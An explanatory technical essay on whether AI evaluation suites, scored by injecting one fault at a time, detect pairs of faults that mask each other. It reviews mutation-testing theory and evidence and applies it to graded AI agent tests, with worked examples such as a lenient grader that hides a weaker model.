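# Whether AI evaluation suites built from single perturbations detect paired perturbations that mask each other

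## What is a single-perturbation suite, and when do two faults mask each other?

An evaluation suite for an AI system is a fixed set of tests. Each test gives the system an input, and a grader (a rule, a program or another model) assigns the output a verdict or a score. Teams run these suites before they release a model, after they edit a prompt, and when a supplier changes a component the system depends on. A suite that passes everything can't reveal faults, so careful teams also test the suite. They usually make one change at a time, such as misspelling a word in the input, deleting an instruction or removing a tool, and check whether the results change. Each controlled change is called a perturbation, and a single-perturbation suite is one whose makers chose or approved its tests by this method.

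Systems in use often have several faults at once, as is normal in ordinary software. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (Wong, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) cites two counts in which more than 50% and more than 70% of real faults involved more than two places in the code. If two faults hide each other's effects, a suite can catch each one alone and still pass a system that has both.

### Scoring a suite with deliberate faults

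The vocabulary comes from mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971 and published with Richard DeMillo and Fred Sayward in 1978. The tester puts one small fault into a copy of a working program and runs the test suite on both versions. The faulty copy is called a mutant, and a test kills the mutant when its results on the two versions differ.

For example, a line of code might set c to 1 if a and b are both true, and to 0 otherwise, and a mutant might replace "and" with "or". A test in which a and b are both true gives 1 on both versions, so it doesn't kill the mutant. A test in which only a is true gives 0 on the original and 1 on the mutant, so it kills the mutant if it checks c. A test kills a mutant only if it reaches the changed code, the change produces a wrong value inside the program, and that value reaches an output the test checks. A second fault can prevent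 any of these steps.

A mutant's kill set is the set of tests in the suite that kill it. *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* (Oh, Lee and Yoo, 2021) represents the same information as a "kill vector", a string of ones and zeros with one digit per test. A suite's mutation score is the share of killable mutants that at least one test kills. The score excludes equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave exactly like the original.

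The same ideas apply to AI systems with some adjustment. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) use a small airline service desk where a triage agent hands each request either to an agent that answers common questions or to an agent that books seats. One of their mutants removes the handoff from triage to the question-answering agent. Another removes the rule that forbids the question-answering agent from changing a seat. Each is a first-order mutant, meaning that it differs from the original at exactly one site, and this workflow yields 35 of them. A second-order mutant has two faults, and a higher-order mutant has two or more. The 35 single faults give up to 595 pairs, before excluding those that cannot coexist.

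Whether a test kills a mutant depends on what the test checks. If the tool that looks up common questions starts to return an error, the agent still calls it, so a test that checks only tool calls and handoffs may find no change, while a test that checks the final answer finds a refusal. Kahani and Bagherzadeh found that, of the four mutants with a failing tool in this workflow, two can be killed by checking tool calls and handoffs and three by checking the final answer.

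Language models also vary from run to run, so a single differing result proves little. Kahani and Bagherzadeh run each test three times and count a kill when at least two runs on the mutant differ from the original's majority behaviour. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression testing of AI agents, counts a kill when the verdict flips, the pass rate rises or falls significantly and by at least a minimum amount, or the distribution of outputs shifts.

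Equivalent mutants are also harder to identify when faults are paired. *AgentAssay* defines an equivalent mutant as one with the same output distribution as the original on every input. No procedure can decide this in general, so the framework presumes equivalence when enough trials on enough scenarios show no significant difference. This shortcut is sensible for single faults but risky for pairs, because two faults that cancel on the chosen scenarios would be presumed equivalent and dropped from the score as harmless. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which scores an agent's tests with faulty versions of its prompt, has a better safeguard. It requires a separate probe, written to trigger the faulty behaviour, to first confirm that the mutant differs.

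### Changes to the input and changes to the system

A tester who perturbs the input learns about the model, while one who perturbs the system learns about the evaluation suite. If rewording a question changes the answer, the model is sensitive to wording. If removing a tool from an agent changes no result, the suite evidently does not cover that tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh make this distinction when they contrast their work with earlier studies that perturb prompts to measure the robustness of models. The word "prompt" can refer to either input or part of the system. A user's message is input, but a developer's standing instructions to an agent belong to the system, so deleting a sentence from them is a fault in the system.

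Masked pairs can arise in the test inputs or in the system being tested. On the input side, a misspelling might lead a model to choose the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and moving the right option to the top of the list might lead it back to the right answer. A tester who applies both changes sees the same answer as before, even though the model is sensitive to each. On the system side, the suite misses two faults that mask each other, though its tests would have caught either one alone.

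### Masking in terms of kill sets

Write $K_A$ for the kill set of fault A, $K_B$ for that of fault B, and $K_{AB}$ for that of the system with both. Fault B masks fault A on a test $t$ when

$$t \in K_A \quad\text{and}\quad t \notin K_{AB}.$$

In test-level masking, which Oh and colleagues describe, a test fails under the first fault but stops failing once the second is added. Suite-level masking is a stronger condition: at least one test fails under fault A alone ($K_A$ is non-empty), but no test fails when both faults are present ($K_{AB}$ is empty). The worrying case is when $K_B$ is also non-empty, because the suite then detects each fault alone but misses the pair.

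An invented case shows the difference. An agent has the instruction to ask customers before it books a seat. Fault A deletes the instruction, and a test that looks for unauthorised bookings catches it. Fault B breaks the booking tool, and a test that makes an ordinary booking catches that. With both faults present the agent tries to book without asking and cannot, so the first test passes again. The second test still fails. One test has lost its fault, but the suite as a whole still raises an alarm, and somebody will go and look. (When they repair the tool, the unauthorised bookings come back.)

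Wong and colleagues give a small code example with two faults. One replaces "equals" with "does not equal" and sends the program down the wrong branch. The other replaces "less than" with "greater than or equal to" and inverts the returned value. Of three tests, two kill each fault alone, and only one kills the pair. Their search looks for such pairs, which Yue Jia and Mark Harman had named strongly subsuming mutants. For a combination to qualify, every test that kills it must also kill each of its parts alone, and at least one test must kill it. The second condition excludes suite-level masking by definition. It is useful in practice because, when no test kills a pair, the results don't distinguish a pair that is equivalent to the original program from a dangerous one, whose faults cancel on the tests but cause errors on other inputs.

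What makes a pair cancel on a given test? Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2017), in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, model a program as two stages, $g$ and then $h$. Fault A turns the first stage into $g_a$ and fault B turns the second into $h_b$. Masking on input $i$ means

$$h_b(g_a(i)) = h(g(i)),$$

so the faulty second stage, fed a wrong value, happens to return what the healthy program would have returned. The coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which detect all simple faults also detect a high percentage of complex ones, amounts to a bet that this is rare. Oh and colleagues add a condition: the two places should be connected, with a value at one affecting the value at the other, or a change in one is unlikely to hide a change in the other.

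Some authors define "masking" differently. In *Debugging the Undebuggable*, Al-Bataineh (2025) uses it to mean that one fault fails so badly that the other no longer shows, as when an early crash prevents a later miscalculation. This matters a great deal for repairing the program but less for detection, because the crash itself fails the test and the pair does not go unnoticed.

### Sub-additive and synergistic pairs

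Kill sets record only whether a test noticed. When the result is a number, one can also ask how the two effects combine, and epidemiologists, who study combined risk factors, have a standard measure for it. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives it as the interaction contrast:

$$IC = R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00}.$$

Here $R_{11}$ is the result with both changes, $R_{10}$ and $R_{01}$ are the results with each alone, and $R_{00}$ is the result with neither. The contrast is zero when the two effects are additive.

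Suppose a model scores 0.80, one fault lowers the score to 0.70, and another lowers it to 0.74. If the pair scores 0.68, the joint loss is 12 points, while the separate losses add up to 16. This pair is sub-additive, with a contrast of +0.04. The faults overlap, but the 12-point drop is still visible, so nothing is masked. Now suppose each fault alone lowers the score by one point and the two together lower it to 0.55. The contrast is −0.23 and the pair is synergistic. Single perturbations don't predict that drop, but the same tests would detect it in a system that had both faults. Masking is the opposite problem, where at least one fault has a visible effect alone but the pair has none.

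Complete masking of a score means $R_{11} = R_{00}$, which makes the contrast equal to the sum of the two separate drops, $(R_{00} - R_{10}) + (R_{00} - R_{01})$. If both faults lower the score by 10 points, they mask each other completely only if the contrast is 0.20, a large interaction. If one lowers the score and the other raises it, the two terms offset each other, and the contrast can be tiny or exactly zero. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* sorts joint effects into super-additive, additive and sub-additive, but warns that the factors must not be protective, so these epidemiological labels were not meant for the second case.

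### A constructed example: the lenient grader

In this invented example, a model answers 80% of a suite's questions correctly, and a faultless grader reports 0.80. Fault A lowers the model's true accuracy to 0.70. Fault B makes the grader pass one third of all wrong answers, though it still passes every right one.

| Faults present | True accuracy | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.80 |
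| A (weaker model) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B (lenient grader) | 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.20/3 ≈ 0.867 |
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.70 + 0.30/3 = 0.80 |

With both faults, the report is identical to the one with no faults. The arithmetic is a special case of a relation that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states for imperfect graders. If $\theta$ is the true accuracy, $q_1$ the share of right answers the grader accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers it rejects, the reported score is $q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$. In the example, $q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 2/3$.

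The interaction contrast is 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.867 + 0.80, or about 0.03, which is small next to the 10 points of lost accuracy that the pair conceals. In this setting the contrast equals the drop in accuracy times the share of wrong answers that the grader passes. Both factors are smaller when the masked fault is smaller, so the contrast shrinks quickly. A grader that passes one wrong answer in eleven hides a two-point drop, and the contrast is then below 0.002, too small for any evaluation of ordinary size to detect.

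Even the 0.03 depends on the choice of scale, a point *Synergy and Attenuation of Work-Related Factors in Musculoskeletal Disorders* makes about interaction in general. If we use failure rates and multiply the effects instead of adding them, fault A multiplies the reported failure rate by 1.5 and fault B multiplies it by 2/3, so together they leave it unchanged. The faults do not interact on that scale, yet they mask each other perfectly. A small interaction therefore does not rule out masking, and screening pairs for large interactions will miss cases like this.

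More runs do not help detect the pair either, because the two versions have equal pass rates when both faults are present. Detecting fault A alone nine times out of ten at the 5% significance level takes about 317 runs on each version, according to the sample-size formula in *AgentAssay*.

Results on individual questions can show changes that the total score does not. Out of 100 questions, fault A causes wrong answers on 10 that the model used to get right. If the grader's leniency falls at random, it passes about 3 of those 10, and on these one fault masks the other in the sense of Gopinath and colleagues. The other 7 now fail, but the total stays the same because the grader also passes about 7 of the 20 answers that were already wrong. Roughly 13 of the 100 verdicts have changed. This loosens the condition that Oh and colleagues set for code, since two faults can cancel in the total score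 even when they affect entirely separate questions.

Errors do cancel like this in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judges whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. Its 24 errors, 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, shift the estimated rate by only 0.040. It is also plausible for a grader to pass a third of wrong answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a recall of about 0.2 for a judge of customer-transaction agents in production, measured over patterns of failure rather than single turns.

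*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that recovers the true accuracy from the reported score, using $q_0$ and $q_1$ measured on human-labelled answers. Here it would return 0.70, but only if the labels were made after the grader went wrong. If a team uses values from an earlier check that found the grader faultless, it will get 0.80 again.

Detection also depends on the direction of the test, and many release checks test only for a drop. The sequential test in *AgentAssay*, for example, tests whether the pass rate is at or above a threshold or has fallen below it by some margin, so it would not flag a rise from 0.80 to 0.867. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* counts a mutant as killed when at least one test fails, and a grader that became more lenient would never make a test fail. Under either rule, fault B, the lenient grader, escapes even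 on its own. A two-sided comparison catches A and B individually, so a suite that uses one earns a perfect mutation score on these two faults but still misses the pair. *AgentAssay* contains both kinds of rule, so a team could credit its suite with catching the lenient grader in the mutation score and then let the same fault pass the release check.

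## Why should tests that catch single faults also catch pairs, and do they in ordinary software?

Testers who score a suite with single faults don't believe that a perfect score rules out cases like the lenient grader, but they assume such cases are rare. They hope so because if tests that catch the single faults nearly always catch combinations too, nobody has to run the combinations. The single faults of the small airline service desk can form up to 6,545 triples, and an ordinary program has thousands of single faults.

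### The coupling effect and its two versions

In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) wrote that "in many cases" tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones, which they called the coupling effect. They had experiments on Fortran programs but no proof. Yujie Liu's reading notes on the paper mention more than 22,000 higher-order mutants, all of which the tests killed.

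Jeff Offutt, who studied the hypothesis in papers of 1989 and 1992, pointed out that it contains two claims. The mutation coupling effect, which concerns injected faults, is that tests that kill all first-order mutants also kill most higher-order mutants. The general coupling effect, which concerns faults of any origin, including those programmers make, is that tests that detect all simple faults also detect most complex ones. Liu, in notes on *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect*, takes Offutt's definition of a simple fault as one that a single change to one statement can repair. Offutt regarded the effect as probabilistic because anyone can construct a complex fault that escapes the tests.

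Experiments on mutants support only the mutation version of the coupling effect. Bybro (2003) makes this reservation in *A Mutation Testing Tool for Java Programs* because nobody has established that higher-order mutants resemble real complex bugs. Gopinath and colleagues cite a count by René Just and others in which mutants were a poor match for up to 27% of real faults. A research project at Mälardalen University, *EXACT Experimental Analysis of the Coupling Effect Hypothesis in Software Testing*, treats the effect's existence in real software as an open question. According to the project's description, if the effect does not exist there, mutation analysis is not a reliable way to decide whether a program is thoroughly tested.

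The classic statement is also weak because it covers only suites that detect *all* simple faults, which hardly any real suite does. Gopinath and colleagues therefore replace it with a claim about individual tests: a test that detects a fault alone will still detect it when other faults are present, with a high probability κ that they call the composite coupling ratio. For example, if 20 tests detect fault A or fault B when each is alone, and 19 of those 20 still fail on the program with both, κ is 0.95. A looser ratio, C, also counts tests that fail only on the combination, so it can be larger than κ and even exceed 1.

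### Wah's chain of functions

K. S. How Tai Wah worked out a theory of the effect in a series of papers between 1995 and 2003. He treats a program as a chain of $q$ functions, each of which passes its result to the next, and simplifies heavily:

- All the functions take and return values from the same set of $n$ values, and no function gives the same output for two different inputs.
- Any two faults sit in two separate functions.
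- Every function of the right type is equally likely to be the faulty version (the "democratic assumption").
- The chain is short compared with the number of values, so $q$ is much smaller than $n$.

Bybro considers two functions and one test that detects each fault alone. The pair survives only if the two faulty functions, run in sequence, happen to return the right value on that test. This happens for about $1/n$ of the functions, where $n$ is the number of possible values. With two tests, the share is about $1/n^2$. For Wah's one-to-one functions it is exactly $1/(n^2-n)$, because the second test cannot have the same answer as the first, leaving $n-1$ possible values. If $n$ is 1,000, about one pair in a thousand survives one test and about one in a million survives two.

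Wah also found two conditions under which the coupling effect weakens. One is a long chain of functions. By his rule of thumb, if $p$ healthy functions follow the last faulty one, a combination of faults survives a test with probability $(p+1)/n$. With $n = 1{,}000$ values and nine healthy functions after the last faulty one, that is 1%, compared with 0.1% when none follow. When the chain's length approaches $n$, the coupling effect is no longer reliable.

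The other condition is a trimmed test suite, and it matters more in practice. For ten faults, Wah would want ten tests that each detect nine of them. A tester who wants to save time would keep one test per fault, since that gives the same mutation score. In the trimmed suite, only two tests detect either fault in a given pair. In Wah's suite, all ten do, because each test misses only one fault. If each of these tests misses the pair with probability 1/4, independently of the others, the pair escapes the trimmed suite once in 16 times and Wah's suite about once in a million, a difference the mutation score does not show.

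Figures from Bybro give a rough idea of how much overlap trimming could remove from an ordinary suite. He ran twelve textbook test cases on a small program that reads three side lengths and decides whether the triangle is scalene, isosceles, equilateral or illegal. Together the tests killed 88% of the killable mutants, while their individual scores add up to 274%. So about three tests, on average, caught each killed mutant, and a trimming tool would treat two of them as redundant.

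### Why a second fault seldom restores the right output

Gopinath and colleagues drop the requirements that functions be one-to-one and that they all share one set of values. They also ask a simpler question than Wah did. If a test detects one fault, how likely is a second fault to stop that test from detecting the first?

In their two-stage model, $g$ maps an input to one of $m$ intermediate values, and $h$ maps that value to one of $n$ outputs. The faulty stages are again $g_a$ and $h_b$. Suppose a test with input $i_0$ detects fault A when it is the only fault.

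1. Since the test detects A, $g_a(i_0)$ must differ from $g(i_0)$. Had the first stage returned the right value, the healthy second stage would have returned the right output.
2. With both faults present, the second stage receives the wrong value $g_a(i_0)$. Fault B hides fault A only if $h_b(g_a(i_0)) = h(g(i_0))$.
3. Picture $h_b$ as a table with $m$ rows, one for each intermediate value, where each row contains one of the $n$ outputs. There are $n^m$ possible tables.
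4. Masking dictates the content of one row: the row for the wrong value must contain the right output. The other $m-1$ rows can contain anything, so $n^{m-1}$ tables mask.
5. If all tables are equally likely, the probability of masking is

$$\frac{n^{m-1}}{n^m} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

Suppose each stage takes and returns a single digit, the correct output is 7, and fault A makes the first stage return 4. There are ten billion possible second stages, and one billion of them turn a 4 into a 7, so with a second stage picked at random, the test would miss the faults one time in ten. If the output is a 32-bit number, the chance is below one in four billion.

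The count of $n^m$ tables includes the healthy $h$, which is not a fault, but excluding it makes almost no difference unless both $m$ and $n$ are very small.

The probability that fault A hides fault B has to be calculated separately. Gopinath and colleagues hold the faulty second stage constant, vary the first, and get $1/m$. This is too optimistic in general because it assumes that exactly one intermediate value leads the faulty second stage to the right output. If the second stage reduces a million intermediate values to a handful of outputs, a large share of those values may lead to the right one, and the probability of masking equals that share. Averaged over all second stages, the probability is again $1/n$, so the average depends on the number of final outputs whichever fault hides the other.

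Loops do not change the result. Suppose a faulty stretch of code runs repeatedly. After the first pass a fraction $1/n$ of the wrong values have turned right by accident. On the next pass $1/n$ of those stay right and $1/n$ of the others become right, which makes

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

Crashes and early exits only help, because a run that has already failed visibly gives later faults no chance to repair it.

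Gopinath and colleagues disagree with Wah about long programs. They merge each healthy function with a faulty neighbour, reasoning that the suite has already detected each fault through all the healthy functions around it. The masking rate then stays at $1/n$ however long the chain is, whereas they read Wah as predicting exponential weakening. Working out the formula they quote from Wah makes the disagreement look smaller. For a chain of ten functions and one test, there are 1,013 ways to have two or more faulty functions, and the number expected to escape detection is 1,981/$n$, or just under 2/$n$ per combination. The number of masked combinations therefore grows rapidly with chain length because there are more combinations, while the share that escapes hardly changes.

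### Weak and strong interaction

The derivation works only if the two faults can be placed in separate stages. Gopinath and colleagues call this weak interaction, because fault A can then affect fault B only by passing it a different value. In a strong interaction, one fault changes what the other means, and the two can't be separated into stages.

Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a one-line function that swaps two values, returning $(y, x)$ when given $(x, y)$. Changing the first item of the returned pair makes the function return $(x, x)$, and changing the second makes it return $(y, y)$. With both changes it returns $(x, y)$, so it does nothing. Each single-fault version discards one of the two inputs, and no later stage can recover it, so running one version after the other cannot reproduce this behavior. Gopinath and colleagues therefore treat the combination as a new fault.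 The theory does not cover it, and tests that catch the two single faults are not guaranteed to catch it.

The tests in the swap example still work if they compare both returned values, because any input with two different numbers exposes all three faulty versions. But suppose each test compares only the sum of the two values. For the input (1, 2), the correct sum is 3. One fault gives 2, the other gives 4, and the two together give 3. Whenever the two numbers differ, each fault alone changes the sum, but the pair leaves it unchanged. A suite of such tests kills both first-order mutants but can never kill the pair, even though the formula would put the risk near zero because the number of possible sums is enormous.

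Gopinath and colleagues prove that weak interaction also limits which inputs can make a program fail. If fault A alone causes failures on a set of inputs $i$, and fault B alone on a set $j$, the program with both can fail only on inputs in $i$ or $j$. On any other input, the first stage passes on the right value and the second stage handles it correctly. They concede that loops can break this limit, because a faulty function may then receive its own output.

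The proof has a gap even without loops. It works if $i$ is the set of inputs on which the *first stage* goes wrong, but Gopinath and colleagues define $i$ by the output of the whole program, and a correct second stage may absorb a small error from the first. Suppose the second stage rounds to the nearest ten, and fault A turns 41 into 42. The output is 40 either way, so a test on this input misses the fault. Now suppose fault B makes the second stage round up from 42 instead of from 45. It still returns 40 for the correct value 41, but it returns 50 for 42. On this input, neither fault alone changes the output but the two together do, although they are in different stages. So separable faults can also form a synergistic pair, when a correct component had been absorbing the errors from one of them.

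### When faults are not equally likely

Steps 1 to 4 of the derivation hold for any faults that separate. Only step 5 needs equal likelihood, and it needs less than the full democratic assumption. The one row for the wrong value must be equally likely to contain any of the $n$ outputs.

Real faults are small edits to working code rather than random tables, and a slightly wrong sorting routine does not become a random shuffle. Gopinath and colleagues think that this makes masking rarer still. A slightly faulty second stage agrees with the healthy one on most values. The healthy stage turned the wrong value from fault A into a visibly wrong output, which is how the test detected A, so the faulty stage will usually do the same. They also consider three cases. If the wrong value sends the program down a path that avoids fault B, the output is the same as with A alone, and the test catches it.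 If fault B crashes the program, the test catches that too. If B runs and alters the output, the faults mask each other only if the altered output is exactly right. They admit that they cannot put probabilities on these cases and that data must settle the question.

The argument is decent for unrelated faults but fails for related ones. For example, one module might report a length in centimetres where it should report metres, and a later module might wrongly divide by 100. Each fault is a one-line mistake that programmers do make, and each alone gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of 100. Together they give the right answer on every test that uses this path. If they did so on every input, the program would be correct. But the pair does harm if another sensor also feeds the later module, in metres, and the suite has no test for that sensor. Programmers even create such pairs deliberately,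 when they fix a symptom downstream of its cause. The formula predicts almost no masking because the number of possible lengths is huge, yet the probability here is close to 1 because the second fault reverses the first.

### When there are few possible outputs

Gopinath and colleagues note that functions with fewer possible outputs are more prone to masking. The extreme case is a single wire in a digital circuit, which is either 0 or 1. Suppose a second stage should pass the wire's value through unchanged. It can be faulty in three ways: it can invert the value, always return 0 or always return 1. If fault A passes on a 0 where there should be a 1, two of these three faults hide it, because inverting the value and always returning 1 both produce the correct output.

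Perhaps this is why circuit engineers encountered the problem first. F. J. O. Dias published *Fault masking in combinational logic circuits* in 1975, three years before the coupling effect was named. According to Gopinath and colleagues, he derived an algebraic expression for the number of faults one must consider to detect all multiple faults. He did not rely on masking being rare. Kalpesh Kapoor later proved that the coupling effect exists for logical faults, so it persists even when outputs have only two values.

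In software, how likely a function is to hide faults depends on how much information it destroys. Several studies that Gopinath and colleagues review found that functions with many possible inputs and few possible outputs tend to hide faults. In one of these studies, about one test in ten showed failed error propagation, meaning that the program went wrong internally but the error never reached the output.

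An AI evaluation usually ends in a verdict of pass or fail, so $n$ is 2 and the formula gives κ = 1/2. Applying the formula this way is an inference, because Gopinath and colleagues tested their theory on Java libraries, not on graded answers. Many of the texts a language model can produce earn the same verdict, so the vast number of possible texts does not imply a κ close to 1. The useful number is the share of outputs that would earn the same verdict as the healthy system. That share is 1/4 for a multiple-choice question with four equally likely options and one right answer, and 1/2 for a pass/fail verdict with nothing else known.

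A coin toss is a poor safeguard for one test but a good one for many. If $k$ tests detect fault A alone, and fault B silences each of them independently with probability 1/2, the chance that all of them go quiet is

$$2^{-k}.$$

The chance is 1/8 for three tests, 1/32 for five and about one in a thousand for ten. Suite-level masking also requires the tests that detect only fault B to pass, which lowers the chance further.

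This result depends mostly on the tests being independent, which means that fault A sends them to different rows of the table in step 3. Suppose that fault A makes an agent refuse every request with the same sentence. Forty tests detect it, and all forty land on one row. If fault B is a grader that accepts this sentence, it hides fault A on all forty tests. The chance is then 1/2, the same as with a single test. Faults in shared components will often behave like this, because a grader that marks one kind of answer wrongly does so on every test.

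The 1/2 assumes a faulty grader that passes and fails answers at random, and the probability can be higher. If the grader passes 90% of answers regardless of quality, ten independent tests all pass with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The argument doesn't apply to a team that compares only total scores, because the total is in effect a single test. This is how the lenient grader hid the weaker model.

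### The evidence from mutants

Offutt tested the mutation version by brute force. Bybro reports that one of Offutt's programs, similar to Bybro's own triangle program, had 951 first-order mutants and 350,982 second-order mutants. Offutt constructed a test set that killed all the first-order mutants, then ran it on the second-order mutants. Ten survived, or about one in 35,000. Gopinath and colleagues report that, across Offutt's and earlier experiments, such test sets killed up to 99% of second-order mutants and 99% of the third-order mutants sampled.

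The triangle suite missed about one pair of faults in 35,000, even though a program of this kind has only four possible answers. With $n = 4$, the formula gives each test a 1/4 chance of missing a pair, so a miss rate that low would take seven or eight independent tests per pair. Alternatively, most pairs of faults in the program may not interfere with each other. The published totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

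However, Offutt's suite killed every first-order mutant, and few suites in practice do. Bybro also shows that the score depends heavily on which mutants are counted. Many mutants are near-duplicates, meaning that nearly every test that kills one kills the other. When he kept only the mutants without a near-duplicate, 23 of 108 remained, and the score of the same twelve test cases fell from 88% to 48%. A suite that seems nearly perfect on single faults may therefore be far from meeting the premise of the coupling effect.

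### The evidence from real changes

For the general version, Gopinath and colleagues needed real faults, and they found a neat source. Apache Commons is a family of open-source Java libraries with a public record of every change. Undoing an old change in today's version of a library often brings back an old bug. They did this for the recorded changes in 25 libraries, left the tests in their latest state, and kept the reversals that compiled and made at least one test fail. That left 510 faulty patches out of 5,208. They then drew random pairs within each library, at most 100 per library, and ran the full suite on each. After they removed pairs that did not compile, 1,126 were left. (Two of the 25 libraries had only one faulty patch each, so the pairs come from 23.)

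They sorted the results into classes that Yue Jia and Mark Harman had defined for higher-order mutants. Each class depends on how the pair's kill set, $K_{AB}$, compares with the kill sets of the single faults.

| Class | Condition | Pairs out of 1,126 |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | at least one test that kills A or B alone also kills the pair | 1,126 |
| Decoupled | no test that kills A or B alone kills the pair | 0 |
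| Subsuming | fewer tests kill the pair than kill A or B alone | 56 |
| Strongly subsuming | subsuming, and the tests that kill the pair (at least one) all kill both A and B alone | 2 |

A subsuming pair is harder to detect than its parts taken together. It can also be coupled, as all 56 were here, so the classes overlap. A pair that no test kills would count as decoupled under this condition, so the zero in that row means that the suites detected all 1,126 pairs. This is the study's most relevant result for suite-level masking. If the pairs were independent draws, zero cases in 1,126 would put the true rate of undetected pairs below about 0.27% with 95% confidence. The same faulty patch appears in many pairs, so they are not quite independent and the real limit is somewhat higher.

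Gopinath and colleagues estimated κ, their more famous result, by plotting the number of tests that detected each pair's faults separately against the number of those tests that still detected them together. A straight line through zero had a slope of 0.99916 (95% confidence interval 0.998 to 1.000). The ratio C, which includes newly failing tests, was 0.99931. On average, a pair made only 0.04 tests fail that had passed with each fault alone, and they take this as a sign that strong interactions are about as rare as masking.

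But a slope of this kind gives most of its weight to pairs with many failing tests. A pair with 100 failing tests counts 400 times as much as a pair with five. In the beanutils library, an average of 4.80 tests detected the faults separately but only 1.60 detected them together, so two thirds of the detections were lost. Beanutils had five faulty patches, and therefore at most ten pairs, and it barely affects the overall figure. In 15 of the 23 libraries, the average number of lost detections was zero to two decimal places.

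Gopinath and colleagues observe that when separate faults make few tests fail, some of those tests pass once the faults are combined, and that this loss fades as the number of failing tests grows. Faults that only one or two tests detect are the ones that a suite could miss entirely in combination, and κ is least informative about them because it is an average over tests. A κ of 0.999 could come from a suite that misses one pair in a thousand completely and loses no tests on the other pairs, or from a suite that loses an occasional test but never misses a pair.

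### From two faults to sixty-four

Faults have more chances to mask each other when a system contains many of them. In a second experiment, Gopinath and colleagues combined 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 random faulty patches in commons-math, the largest library, and 342 of the combinations compiled. The table shows their averages per combination. The shares in the fourth column are calculated from the second and third columns.

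| Patches combined | Tests that detect them separately | Of those, tests that go quiet | Share that goes quiet | Newly failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.67 | 0.03 | 0.4% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 14.67 | 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 30.53 | 0.17 | 0.6% | 0.06 |
| 16 | 59.25 | 0.42 | 0.7% | 0.25 |
| 32 | 109.85 | 1.37 | 1.2% | 0.48 |
| 64 | 220.25 | 3.00 | 1.4% | 2.25 |

Over all of these, κ was 0.990 and C was 0.994. Gopinath and colleagues correctly conclude that masking remains rare in larger combinations, but their theory that its rate stays constant does not quite fit, because the share of silenced tests more than triples between 2 and 64 patches. This growth is far from exponential, so it doesn't support the pessimistic reading of Wah either. With 64 faults in the library, about 217 of the original 220 failing tests still fail.

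Newly failing tests also become more common, rising from none to more than two per combination. These failures make a faulty system easier to notice, but they are also a sign that the combination does things none of its parts did. Tests written for the parts detect such behavior only by luck.

### Random pairs and pairs that mask

These are good results for anyone who tests ordinary software, and Gopinath and colleagues can fairly call theirs the first confirmation of the general coupling effect. But the study's design favors the hypothesis in two ways. First, programmers who fix a bug often add a test for it, and the latest suite contains all the tests added over the years, so it may well have dedicated tests for the faults in the study, which it would not have for a new fault. Second, the experiment excluded the reversals that no test detected, about nine in ten. Many of these were surely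 harmless, but the suite gave little or no protection against any that were real bugs.

The pairs were also random. Two changes picked at random from a library of 80,000 lines will usually affect unrelated functions, in which case neither can mask the other. We can't tell from the Apache figures how many of the 1,126 pairs are connected in the sense that Oh and colleagues require. If only one pair in twenty is, a masking rate of 2% among connected pairs would be only 0.1% overall. So the high κ reflects both how rarely faults interact and how rarely they cancel when they do, while the formula $1-1/n$ applies only to faults that interact.

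Random sampling is a weak way to find the exceptions, so Wong and colleagues search for hard pairs instead. The commons-math library had 142 faulty patches, which can form 10,011 pairs, and the first experiment ran at most 100 of them. If ten of the 10,011 pairs escaped the suite entirely, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 90% of the time.

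## How are AI test suites scored with single injected faults?

The methods for scoring AI test suites come from ordinary software testing, including the practice of injecting one fault at a time and assuming that tests that detect single faults will also detect most combinations of them (the coupling effect). *AgentAssay* includes a theorem that extends this assumption to AI agents, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh scored four test suites on more than a thousand faulty workflows. Neither work tested any pairs of faults.

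### Changing one component of an agent

*AgentAssay* describes an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a language model and some orchestration logic, which is the control flow that decides what the agent does next. A mutation operator is a rule that produces a mutant by changing exactly one of these components. The framework has twelve operators:

- **Prompt:** replace an instruction word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, insert irrelevant text or delete an instruction.
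- **Tools:** remove a tool, reorder the list of tools or put misleading information into a tool's description.
- **Model:** swap in a different model of the same tier, or an older or weaker one.
- **Context:** cut the context short, add irrelevant documents or reorder its parts.

The operators don't quite fit the definition. Context isn't one of the four components, and no operator changes the orchestration logic, so none reproduces the missing handoff at the airline service desk. None reproduces a lenient grader either, because the framework treats the grader as part of the test. A suite could therefore score 100% without being tested on either fault.

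The framework discusses unreliable graders and gives the pass rate as the probability that the agent is right times the probability that the grader is right. For the weaker model and lenient grader in the earlier example, this formula gives 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, but the suite's reported pass rate is 0.80. The formula leaves out the wrong answers that the grader passes, and these answers hide the weaker model.

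Whether a mutant changes "exactly one component" also depends partly on how changes are counted. Swapping the model counts as one change, but it may alter everything the agent does, some of it for the better. A first-order mutant of this kind can therefore contain changes that cancel each other out on a test.

### The kill rule

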